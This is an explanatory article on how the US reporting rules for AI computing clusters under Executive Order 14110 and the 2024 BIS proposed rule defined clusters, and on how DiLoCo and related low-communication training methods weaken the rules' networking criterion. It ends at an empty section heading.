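# DiLoCo and the networking test in US reporting rules for AI computing clusters

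## What the reporting rule counted as a computing cluster

Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed on October 30, 2023, required anyone who held a very large AI computing cluster to report it to the Department of Commerce. A computing cluster here means a set of machines that a rule counts as one unit because they can work on one job. Under the order, the machines had to be in one data center (the co-location criterion), be connected by fast network links (the networking criterion), and together reach a minimum number of operations per second (the capacity criterion). Within weeks, Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a way to train one model on separate groups of machines that rarely exchange data. This raised the question of whether a minimum network speed still identifies the machines that matter. The order is no longer in force, and current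 laws use other tests.

A single chip would take far too long to train a large AI model. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Biden signed the order, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a training run of 10^26 operations would take one H100 about 3,200 years. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands of chips. In data-parallel training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model, process different data, and normally combine their updates to the model after every step. Fast links shorten the time this exchange takes. For a model with 100 billion adjustable numbers at 16 bits each, one full set of updates is 1.6 trillion bits, which takes 16 seconds to send at 100 Gbit/s (billions of bits per second) and almost 27 minutes at 1 Gbit/s. The chips sit idle while they wait for the updates, though the step itself may last only seconds.

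A government that wants early notice of powerful models has good reason to ask about this hardware, because chips occupy a physical site and draw a lot of power, which makes them easier to detect than a plan to train a model. Developers have also typically needed more computing power for each new leading model than for the one before, as the research group Epoch AI notes in its criteria for tracking clusters. The Commerce Department said in a notice in the Federal Register (2024) that officials needed to know how many US companies were developing powerful models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so, in order to judge whether the defense industry would have capable and reliable models to draw on.

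### Section 4.2 and its three criteria

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose reporting duties under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing "dual-use foundation models" (broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security) had to report on their training activities, on who held the finished model and how they protected it, and on the results of safety testing. Any company, individual or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" also had to report it, including its location and total computing power. Because possessing a cluster was enough to trigger this duty, a cloud company that rented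 all its machines to an AI developer had to report even if it trained nothing itself.

Section 4.2(b) left it to the Secretary to define which models and clusters were large enough, and to update the definition regularly. Until then, defaults applied. The default for clusters, in 4.2(b)(ii), had three parts, and a cluster had to meet all of them:

- its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
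- they were "transitively connected by data center networking of over 100 Gbit/s";
- their "theoretical maximum computing capacity" for AI training was 10^20 operations per second, in either integer or floating-point arithmetic.

Machines are "transitively connected" if data can pass between them, directly or through other machines, over links that all run at more than 100 Gbit/s. If one 400 Gbit/s link joins machine A to machine B and another joins B to machine C, all three count as one set, even without a direct link between A and C. If the link between B and C ran at only 50 Gbit/s, C would not be part of the set. Without the word "transitively", the definition might have covered almost nothing, because machines in a large cluster connect through layers of switches and none has its own cable to every other. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes clusters built as "islands",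 with high bandwidth inside each island and less between them. Under the order, such islands would still have formed one set if they shared a data center and the links between them ran at more than 100 Gbit/s.

Section 3 of the order has 33 entries of definitions, including "omics" and "Open RAN", but none for a computing cluster, a data center or data center networking. It is therefore unclear whether 100 Gbit/s referred to each link or to all the links between two machines together. A server with two 100 Gbit/s ports has no single link over the limit, but it can send 200 Gbit/s in total. Forty such links between two halls carry 4,000 Gbit/s, and still no single link exceeds the limit. It is also unclear whether a campus of several buildings under one owner is a single data center. The order did define integer and floating-point operations, but it didn't specify their numerical precision.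 A chip's speed depends on this precision, which is the number of bits used for each number.

### How many chips the capacity criterion meant

An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so a capacity of 10^20 operations per second requires about 101,000 chips. At 8-bit precision the same chip runs about twice as fast, so about 50,500 are enough. Nvidia also advertises a further doubling for "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips calculations on numbers that developers have set to zero in a fixed pattern. An owner who counted 8-bit operations with sparsity would reach the threshold with roughly 25,000 chips. Two owners with identical hardware could therefore have disagreed about whether they had anything to report.

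The 16-bit figure is close to the size at which a cluster becomes hard to power in one place. SemiAnalysis, writing about clusters of 100,000 H100s, observed that 155 megawatts is difficult to deliver at a single location. A contribution to a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, relays a Microsoft engineer's complaint that putting more than 100,000 H100s in a single US state would bring down the power grid. It concludes that training has to spread over several data centers. This matters for the co-location criterion even without any new training method. If an owner had split 110,000 H100s equally between two data centers because one site lacked enough power, each half would have counted at 16 bits as a separate cluster of about half the reportable size, however fast the connection between them.

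### Where else the definition mattered

The reporting trigger for models in 4.2(b)(i) did not depend on any cluster. It covered every model whose training compute (the total number of operations used to train it) exceeded 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A US developer who spread such a run over ten small sites would have avoided the cluster report but would still have had to report the model. Without the cluster report, officials would not have been told where the machines were, or about capacity that the owner had not yet used for a large run.

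Foreign customers of US cloud companies were not subject to any such backstop. Section 4.2(c) directed the Secretary to propose regulations under which cloud providers would report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential uses in malicious cyber activity. Until the Secretary set other conditions, 4.2(c)(iii) counted a model as having that potential only if it required more than 10^26 operations *and* was trained on a cluster that met the same three criteria. A foreign developer could have stayed outside this clause without any unusual technique, for example by renting 40,000 H100s in one ordinary data center. Those chips fall short of 10^20 operations per second at both 16-bit and 8-bit precision, yet they can complete 10^26 16-bit operations in 29 days at their theoretical maximum, or in about 73 days at a more realistic 40 percent of it. Commerce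 published its proposal for the cloud regulations on January 29, 2024, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the business association, commented on it that April.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

Commerce drew on the Secretary's power to replace the defaults on September 11, 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys defense suppliers, published a proposed rule to make the reporting permanent. Each quarter, US persons, including the foreign branches of US companies, would email BIS about any large training run or cluster they had or planned within six months, then have 30 days to answer its questions. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), a company that failed to comply risked a fine of up to $10,000, and an individual risked up to a year in prison. BIS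 estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

The new definition of a cluster differed from the old one in each of its parts.

| Criterion | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Co-location | A single data center | None |
| Networking | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s |
| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity |

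The phrase "without sparsity" removed one of the doublings described above. Under a note to the rule, a multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations, as it did in Nvidia's own figures. The rule did not specify a numerical precision, so the threshold could still mean anything from about 50,500 to 101,000 H100s.

Of the other two changes, the higher speed threshold takes machines out of the definition, while dropping the co-location requirement brings machines in. How many it would have brought in depends on which of two wordings in the notice applies. In the preamble, where BIS asked for comments, the machines are connected by "networking" of over 300 Gbit/s. In the rule text, which would have become law, they are connected by "data center networking". For example, under the order, two data centers with 60,000 H100s each and a single 400 Gbit/s line between them were two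 clusters, each too small to report at 16-bit precision. Under the preamble's wording, they are one cluster of about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second, which the owner must report. Under the rule text, they are one cluster only if a long-distance line counts as data center networking, a term BIS did not define. If the term covers only the network inside a building, the rule would in effect still require co-location.

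BIS did not say why it chose 300 Gbit/s or why it dropped the single-data-center requirement. It explained at length why the government wanted the information, but only invited comments on the numbers. BIS may have chosen 300 to fall between two generations of Nvidia chips. SemiAnalysis reports that H100 clusters generally connect each chip at 400 Gbit/s, while clusters of the previous generation, the A100, commonly used 200. If that was the reason, the change would probably have exempted few real clusters, because a cluster would need about 320,000 A100s to reach 10^20 operations per second.

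The public comments do not settle the matter either. Chaudhry (2024), in *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, came closest to addressing the definition. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, he proposed a registry of large collections of chips. He defined them in the order's original words, including the single-data-center and 100 Gbit/s conditions that BIS had just proposed to drop, but did not comment on either change. In a footnote, he criticized the capacity threshold. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second can complete a 10^26-operation run in 11 days, so he suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold, since it is roughly the capacity needed to finish such a run in one quarter. That is about 10,100 H100s at 16 bits, so the lower threshold would have covered the foreign customer with 40,000.

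The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI 2024), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, found a different gap. The four topics that BIS listed for its follow-up questions all dealt with models, even though the order had expressly required the location and computing power of clusters. MIRI recommended a fifth topic for clusters, covering the types and numbers of chips and the specifications of the links between them. It also wanted information on customers who used less computing power than the reporting threshold, because such use could be a sign of evasion. BIS could have used the answers about links to see which clusters its networking criterion covered, so that suggestion is perhaps the most useful for anyone who later had to revise the criterion's threshold.

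Industry groups were mostly concerned with the reporting workload and how to count computing power. The software association SIIA (2024) and CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) asked for a consistent counting method and for clarity on clusters that stay in operation after a first report. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked whether a company must report the same cluster every quarter. The Center for Data Innovation made a more basic objection in its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), arguing that computing power is a poor measure of risk and that BIS should set thresholds by what models can do. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) accepts computing power as an interim threshold that should change over time. Neither the three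 industry groups nor the Center for Data Innovation discussed network speed or co-location.

### The survey and the revocation

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) collected information once, through a mandatory survey issued on January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. BIS called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024). The survey went to companies that BIS had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models, so an owner of a large cluster with no such plans may not have received it. The Defense Production Act keeps the answers confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many clusters companies reported or how they interpreted the three criteria.

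The Institute for Law & AI judged from the public comments that a court challenge was unlikely and that the reporting requirements would last unless the next administration scrapped them. Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office, and three days later ordered a review of the actions agencies had taken under it. The proposed rule appears to have lapsed without a formal end. FR Tracker (2024), a website that follows federal rulemaking, lists it as a proposal with a closed comment period and no effective date. The AGORA policy database entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also lists it as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from November 2024 and doesn't cover later events. Neither source records a final rule or a withdrawal.

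## How DiLoCo trains a model over slow connections

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a form of data-parallel training without the exchange after every step. Each island, a group of machines with fast links to each other, trains its own copy of the model for up to hundreds of steps before sending anything to the other islands, so the links between islands can be slow. Arthur Douillard is first author on the paper that introduced DiLoCo and has led or co-led two major revisions of the method.

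DiLoCo's stated purpose is practical. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) argued that a single cluster with many chips is difficult to build and maintain, and that several smaller ones might be easier to find. They also wanted to combine islands that have different types of chips, and to keep training when an island drops out. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) hoped to see groups of small models trained on loosely connected machines around the world, to use more of the available computing power. In *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a post on Google DeepMind's website, Douillard (2026) also wrote of using spare chips wherever they are. The post does not mention the reporting rule or who should be able to train large models.

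### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has the same steps:

1. Every island starts from the same weights (the model's parameters).
2. Each island trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data. H is the synchronization interval. For these inner steps the islands use AdamW, a standard optimizer that sets a separate step size for every weight from its recent gradients and also shrinks the weights slightly.
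3. Each island subtracts its new weights from the old shared ones.
4. The islands average these differences.
5. An outer optimizer, Nesterov momentum, uses the average to update the old shared weights. It carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, so that repeated changes in one direction build up.
6. The islands receive the updated weights and start again.

If θ stands for the old shared weights and θᵢ for the weights of island i after its H steps, the average difference among k islands is Δ = (1/k) × Σ(θ − θᵢ). If a single weight starts at 1.00 and two islands change it to 0.90 and 0.80, the differences are 0.10 and 0.20, which average 0.15. Subtracting this from 1.00 gives 0.85, the average of the two islands' weights. Federated averaging, an older method designed for training on mobile phones, uses this average as the new shared weight. With momentum, the weight ends up below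 0.85 if earlier rounds were also lowering it. Douillard and colleagues tried plain averaging as the outer step and found that it performed poorly by comparison.

The main DiLoCo experiment trained a model with 150 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text. The researchers first trained a single model in the ordinary way for 24,000 steps. They then gave each of eight islands a copy to train for another 64,000 steps, in 128 rounds of 500. They grouped the text by similarity so that each island trained on a different kind. They measured the results by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text it was not trained on.

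DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02. Data-parallel training with the same amount of data and computing reached 15.30, although it exchanged updates 500 times as often. A third run with the same amount of data and computing did better than both, reaching 14.72, but it took eight times as many ordinary steps one after another and so would take eight times as long. DiLoCo therefore saves time, but the model learns somewhat less from each calculation. The paper lists this among its limitations.

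The method tolerated long gaps between exchanges. When the islands exchanged differences every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9 percent. Exchanging more often than every 500 steps brought little benefit, so the researchers settled on that number. Even when each island had a 50 percent chance of missing any given exchange, perplexity was at most 2.1 percent worse. But the largest model tested had only 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of the time.

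### Average and peak bandwidth

Each exchange moves the same amount of data however rarely it happens, so the average bandwidth between sites falls in proportion to H. For a model with N parameters, b bits per parameter and steps that last t seconds, each site must send roughly

2 × N × b / (H × t) bits per second.

The 2 comes from "ring all-reduce", the usual way to compute an average over a network. With n sites in a ring, each site cuts its data into n pieces. The sites pass pieces to their neighbors n − 1 times to add them up, then another n − 1 times to share the finished sums. Since each pass moves 1/n of the data, each site sends 2(n − 1)/n times its full data. This factor is 1 for two sites, 1.75 for eight, and approaches 2 as n grows.

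For a model with 100 billion parameters at 16 bits each and steps of 10 seconds, the formula gives 320 Gbit/s when H is 1, as in ordinary data-parallel training. That is above both the order's threshold of 100 Gbit/s and the proposed rule's 300 Gbit/s. When H is 500, the formula gives 0.64 Gbit/s, which a good household fiber connection can carry.

That average is for a transfer spread over the whole interval, but in the original DiLoCo the islands train for 500 steps, or about 83 minutes, without sending anything. Then each island must send 3.2 trillion bits and wait for the result before it can continue. Over a 0.64 Gbit/s line this takes another 83 minutes, so the chips would be idle half the time. To finish the transfer in the time of one step, the islands would need 320 Gbit/s, the same peak as in ordinary training.

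An owner who accepts a little waiting needs much less bandwidth. At 10 Gbit/s the exchange takes just over five minutes, and the chips still spend 94 percent of their time computing. Even the original method could therefore run on connections well below the peak figure, as long as the islands exchange data rarely enough.

### How Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak

Douillard and colleagues made three changes in Streaming DiLoCo to reduce the burst of traffic and the waiting. First, the islands exchange the model in parts of three layers each, on a staggered schedule, instead of all at once. With an interval of 100 steps and two parts, for example, the first part goes out at steps 100 and 200, and the second at steps 150 and 250. Each part is still exchanged every 100 steps, so the total traffic stays the same, but with a 24-layer model the islands never send more than about an eighth of it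 at a time.

The islands also keep training while a part is in transit. When the averaged update arrives a few steps later, each island blends it with what it has learned in the meantime. In tests on a model with 500 million parameters, delays of up to ten steps raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by less than 0.2 percent. The researchers advise a delay of at most five steps, because longer delays save little additional time.

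The last change is to round the differences to 4 bits before sending them. One bit gives the sign and three give an exponent, so an island sends the direction and approximate size of each change. This made no measurable difference to the results, but there is little room to round further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests with a model of 2 billion parameters, in which the loss rose by 0.09 percent at 4 bits but by 32 percent at 2 bits.

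If the 100-billion-parameter model in the example had 108 layers, it would have 36 parts. At 4 bits, each site would send about 22 billion bits per exchange instead of 3.2 trillion. The site would have five steps, or 50 seconds, to deliver them, so the peak rate would be about 0.44 Gbit/s.

Douillard and colleagues used a simulation to estimate how much bandwidth different training methods need between data centers to keep chips computing 95 percent of the time. Data-parallel training needed 100, 200 and 300 Gbit/s for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Streaming DiLoCo needed between 1 and 5 Gbit/s for all three, because larger models have longer steps, which leave more time for each transfer. The simulation ignores the links inside data centers.

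They also trained real models of 1 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Streaming DiLoCo, which exchanged data every 100 steps, ended with the same loss as data-parallel training. On three question-answering tests, it scored slightly higher on two and about two points lower on the third. Its traffic totaled 11 terabytes, compared with 4,418 for data-parallel training. By the researchers' figures, data-parallel training would take 1,097 hours on a 1 Gbit/s connection, and Streaming DiLoCo would take 8.75. With unlimited bandwidth, either would take 6.75 hours.

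### What happens as models and islands multiply

A method that works with a small model may fail with a large one, so Charles, Teston and colleagues, including Douillard, measured how DiLoCo's results change with model size in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). They trained models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight islands, and tuned the settings for each combination. The islands exchanged data every 30 steps. In the 2023 experiments, adding islands also added data and computing. Here the islands shared a fixed amount of training data, so it is easier to see how much splitting a run worsens the model.

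The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with data-parallel training. A positive number means that DiLoCo did worse.

| Model size (parameters) | 2 islands | 4 islands | 8 islands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

Using more islands made the result worse at every model size, but the penalty shrank as the models grew. Charles and colleagues predicted from these results that DiLoCo with two islands would beat data-parallel training above several billion parameters. They confirmed the prediction by training models of 4 and 10 billion parameters.

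DiLoCo with a single island also beat data-parallel training at every tuned model size, by 0.1 to 0.4 percent, even though a single island has no other island to exchange data with. Some of DiLoCo's performance therefore comes from the outer step itself, which a developer could use just as well inside one data center. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one island to two removed most of that gain.

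By the bandwidth formula, the example model needs an average of about 10.7 Gbit/s at 16 bits if the interval H is 30, compared with 0.64 Gbit/s if H is 500. The higher figure is still far below 100 Gbit/s, but the figure of "500 times less communication" comes from much smaller models.

### A training run across four US regions

In all the versions described so far, one slow or broken island can hold up the others. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this dependence. A central program called the syncer, which runs on ordinary processors, keeps the shared weights. It collects a part of the model from whichever islands are ready, waits briefly for any that are nearly done, and sends out the updated part. Islands that have processed more data since the last exchange count for more in the average. An island that fails can later copy the current state from a healthy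 one and rejoin.

This design is mainly meant to improve reliability, so it could appeal even to a developer with plenty of bandwidth. The Decoupled DiLoCo team simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year. With eight islands, the system spent 88 percent of its time on useful work. The figure for conventional training was 58 percent if it could drop failed machines and continue, and 27 percent if it couldn't. The chart in Douillard's post shows only the 27 percent figure for conventional training.

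The team also trained a model with 12 billion parameters on machines that were physically far apart. One island was in the Midwest, two were in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the connections between the regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training went about as fast as with all eight islands in one data center, because each exchange finished while the chips were computing the next step.

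Conventional training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The Decoupled DiLoCo team calls this comparison "somewhat contrived", since anyone planning a large conventional run across several sites would reserve more bandwidth in advance. The post gives the speed advantage as more than 20 times, without that qualification. The stronger result is that distance added almost no time to Decoupled DiLoCo's training.

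A chart in the same post puts the bandwidth for conventional training across eight data centers at 198 Gbit/s, compared with 0.84 Gbit/s for Decoupled DiLoCo. Both numbers come from a simulation, not the run across four regions. The simulated model has 5 billion parameters and takes one second per step, and its chips compute 95 percent of the time. The formula above, with the factor of 1.75 for eight sites, gives 140 Gbit/s for the same case, so 198 is plausible.

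Conventional training does not always need that much bandwidth. With five-second steps, it needs 40 Gbit/s across the same eight data centers in the simulation, which is below the order's threshold. With one-second steps and two data centers, it needs 113 Gbit/s. The 0.84 Gbit/s figure also depends on rounding to 4 bits. At 16 bits, Decoupled DiLoCo needs 3.3 Gbit/s.

The evidence on model quality goes up to 9 billion parameters. At that size, Decoupled DiLoCo with eight islands averaged 68.0 on text tests and 55.3 on image tests, while data-parallel training averaged 67.8 and 56.2. Results from outside Google are less favorable. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) examined the method's trade-offs in nanochat, a small open-source project for training chatbots. According to the Decoupled DiLoCo team, DiLoCo in that study did worse than data-parallel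 training even before the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. The team concludes that those later stages do not close an early gap, so a developer would have to avoid the gap in the first stage.

### What each island still needs

DiLoCo relaxes the requirements for links between islands, but not for those inside them. Within an island, the chips still exchange data at every step, as in a conventional run. If a developer divides 100,000 chips evenly among eight islands, each island still needs fast connections among its 12,500 chips.

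Each island must also hold a complete copy of the model and its optimizers' data. AdamW stores two extra numbers for every parameter, and the outer step adds two more, so DiLoCo needs about two-thirds more memory than data-parallel training. Streaming DiLoCo keeps most of the outer step's data in ordinary memory and loads it onto the chips one part at a time, which reduces the extra chip memory to about 2 percent for a model with 100 billion parameters. Even without the outer step's data, such a model needs 1,117 gigabytes according to Douillard and colleagues, which would fill about 14 H100s before any training data is loaded.

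One way around this is to split the model between sites, so that no site has to hold all of it. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* names Pluralis Research as a company that has experimented with this approach, which lets machines with little memory take part. This differs from DiLoCo, in which every island trains the full model.

A developer also cannot make up for small islands simply by adding more of them. In the 2023 experiments, going from eight islands to 64 used eight times as much computing and data but lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. Perplexity with 16 islands was 14.91, slightly lower than with 64.

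## Whether DiLoCo makes the networking test obsolete

DiLoCo makes the networking criterion a poor guide to which machines are training together, because one training run can now use links far slower than 100 Gbit/s. This affects reporting only when an operator's sites each fall below 10^20 operations per second but together exceed it, since the operator would have had to report any site above that threshold anyway.

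### Co-location failed without DiLoCo

A company that lays enough optical fiber between its sites can train across them in the conventional way, exchanging updates after every step. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), and Nvidia tested a similar arrangement with a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), Kryś, Sharma and Egan propose the name "distributed training" for cases like these, in which one organization coordinates several distant sites. They reserve "decentralized training" for runs in which many independent contributors supply the machines without central control. Many writers, including Epoch AI, use "decentralized" for both.

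Epoch AI planned a 10-gigawatt training run to see how far the conventional method could stretch. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, each next to a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters in about 100 days, using 5 × 10^28 operations. Each step would take about five seconds, so the sites would have to finish each exchange within a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5 percent.

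Distance is a small part of the problem, since a signal takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the 4,800 km of fiber that link the sites. The amount of data is much harder to handle. Epoch AI calculates that each pair of neighboring sites would need a connection of about 6 million Gbit/s. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

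Under the 2023 order, this system would have counted as 23 separate clusters. But even the smallest site can perform about 6 × 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision, six times the threshold, so the system's owner would have had to report all 23. Officials would have known about all the machines, but not that they worked as one system. The 2024 proposal would have treated the system as one cluster, at least under the wording in its preamble, because the links are 20,000 times faster than 300 Gbit/s.

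Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses and to split a run only when they can't get enough power in one place. Using several sites requires more permits and adds points of failure, and a future training method might need faster links than the sites have.

### What the networking criterion still describes

Inside an island, chips still exchange data at every step, so the networking criterion describes an island about as well as it described a whole training system in 2023. But the links between islands can be much slower. In Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo across four US regions, the links between regions ran at 2 to 5 Gbit/s. A definition that requires 100 or 300 Gbit/s would therefore count each island as a separate cluster, even though they are all part of one training system.

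That boundary made sense when a slow link was enough to prevent a training run. Epoch AI estimates that a 10 Gbit/s business internet connection can carry one set of updates in under a second only for models of up to 560 million parameters. An island that trains for dozens of steps between exchanges can use the same connection for a far larger model. The 2024 proposal, which raised the threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, therefore moved it further from the speeds DiLoCo needs.

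### The capacity criterion and the largest sites

The capacity criterion does not depend on how a site communicates with other sites, and the largest sites are well above it. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest data centers, such as Anthropic's in New Carlisle, had the computing capacity of about 300,000 H100 chips. That is about 3 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about the same rate when training at 8-bit precision, assuming its chips reach 30 percent of their theoretical speed. The order counted theoretical speed, so by that measure the site had about 10^21 operations per second, ten times the threshold.

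Newer chips also let smaller sites reach the capacity threshold. Performing 10^20 operations per second at 8-bit precision takes nearly 80 megawatts with H100s, based on SemiAnalysis's figure of 155 megawatts for 100,000 of them. It takes about 50 megawatts with the newer chips in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt plan. A fixed threshold therefore covers more sites with each generation of chips, regardless of changes in training methods.

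### Four sites below the threshold

An example shows the remaining gap. Suppose an operator has four sites linked by 5 Gbit/s lines, and each site can perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second, for a total of 1.6 × 10^20. In Google's simulations, Streaming DiLoCo needed 1 to 5 Gbit/s of bandwidth for models of up to 100 billion parameters, so the operator could plausibly train one such model across all four sites.

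The order would have treated them as four clusters because they are in different places and the lines are too slow. Each cluster has 40 percent of the reportable capacity. Under the 2024 proposal, location no longer matters, but the lines are still too slow, so the result is the same. The table shows what changes with faster lines or a single location. It uses the wording in the proposal's preamble, which did not limit the criterion to "data center" networking.

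| Arrangement of the same machines | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Four sites, 5 Gbit/s lines | Four clusters, no report | Four clusters, no report |
| Four sites, 400 Gbit/s lines | Four clusters, no report | One cluster, report due |
| One data center, 400 Gbit/s links | One cluster, report due | One cluster, report due |

The first two rows have the same machines in the same places, but the proposal treats them differently because the lines run at different speeds. Once BIS had dropped co-location, the speed figure alone determined whether separate sites formed a cluster. BIS therefore gave the networking criterion more weight ten months after DiLoCo had shown that a run could do without fast links. However, BIS expected to update the technical figures as technology advanced, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced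 AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

A US developer that used the four sites for a run of more than 10^26 operations would still have had to report the model under either text, because that trigger does not depend on where the operations take place.

If a foreign developer had rented the same sites, the order's interim definition would have required no report, because the foreign customer clause applied only to a cluster that met all three criteria, and there is none here. This gap existed without DiLoCo. The data center with 40,000 H100s, which is about the size of each of the four sites, could already have completed such a run on its own outside the clause. Using all four sites would cut the time to a quarter, or allow a run four times as large in the same time, if splitting the work added no overhead.

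### How large runs over slow links have become

Companies already train leading models across several sites. Kryś and colleagues name GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, although the distances between the data centers are not public. These companies can afford fast private links, so their runs provide little evidence about training over slower ones. The best public evidence on slow links comes from much smaller decentralized projects.

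The largest of these with published results is Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/200 of the order's trigger. Anyone with suitable machines could join, and at least 70 participants contributed during the run. Software scored their work and accepted updates from at most 20 of them in each round.

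The project used SparseLoCo, a method related to DiLoCo. Each participant trained for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then sent only the largest 1.6 percent of its changes, saving the rest to add to later rounds. The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the machines spent about 94.5 percent of their time computing.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants' connections had download speeds of at most 500 Mbit/s and upload speeds of at most 110 Mbit/s. These limits are hard to reconcile with the rest of their description, because in a full round each participant has to download a total of about 300 billion bits of updates from 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s. The numbers fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make the download speed about 4 Gbit/s. Either figure is far below both versions of the networking criterion.

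The model performed comparably to conventionally trained models of similar size. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 67.1, compared with 65.6 for Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and 65.5 for LLM360 K2. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it scored 80.6, below their 84.3 and 82.9. Lidin and colleagues point out that the training data differed, so the scores do not isolate the effect of slow links. LLaMA-2 also dates from 2023, so matching it does not put the model close to the leading models of 2026. The improvement over earlier decentralized training is more impressive. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, scored only 32.7 on MMLU.

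Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in his newsletter Import AI that a training run for a model of 70 to 100 billion parameters would take place by December 2025. Covenant-72B was in training by then, and its paper came out in March 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of decentralized runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, while the training compute of the largest conventional runs grew about fivefold a year. The largest decentralized runs were still about 1,000 times smaller. If both rates held, closing the gap would take about five and a half years, so Epoch AI does not expect decentralized projects to catch up this decade.

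However, a reporting threshold is a fixed number, so decentralized runs can cross it without catching up with centralized ones. At 20-fold growth a year, a run 200 times larger than Covenant-72B would arrive around the end of 2027. Growth has been slower lately. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1, whose technical report came out 15 months earlier. At that pace, a decentralized run would cross the threshold around the middle of 2029. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and both dates assume that projects can keep finding more machines.

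Epoch AI considers the supply of machines a bigger obstacle than bandwidth. It looked at two earlier networks to judge how many machines a decentralized project might attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations per second. At that rate, a project could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, a fifth of the order's trigger. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would pay for roughly a gigawatt of AI computing, enough for a run of 3 × 10^27 operations, 30 times the trigger. Epoch AI concludes from these two cases that decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

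The starting point for that estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI puts the network behind Covenant-72B at 9 × 10^17 operations per second, but Folding@home's peak is only about three times that, not 30. The published details of the run suggest a much smaller network, which processed around 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, or about 7 × 10^16 operations per second. The 30-fold figure is consistent with this lower rate.

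Adding participants also makes each calculation less useful. Epoch AI interprets the DiLoCo scaling results as showing that training across eight islands hurts performance as much as cutting training compute by a third. If the same pattern held at 10,000 islands, a run would need six times as much compute to reach the same performance. A decentralized run of 10^26 operations would then produce a weaker model than a conventional run of that size, but both would count the same toward a threshold based on operations.

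No public project has come near 10^26 operations over slow links, so claims about runs of that size depend on models of how training behaves. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) used a simulation to argue that runs above most regulatory thresholds are feasible on scattered small clusters. This result depends on extrapolating well beyond any completed run.

### Whether thresholds based on computing power survive

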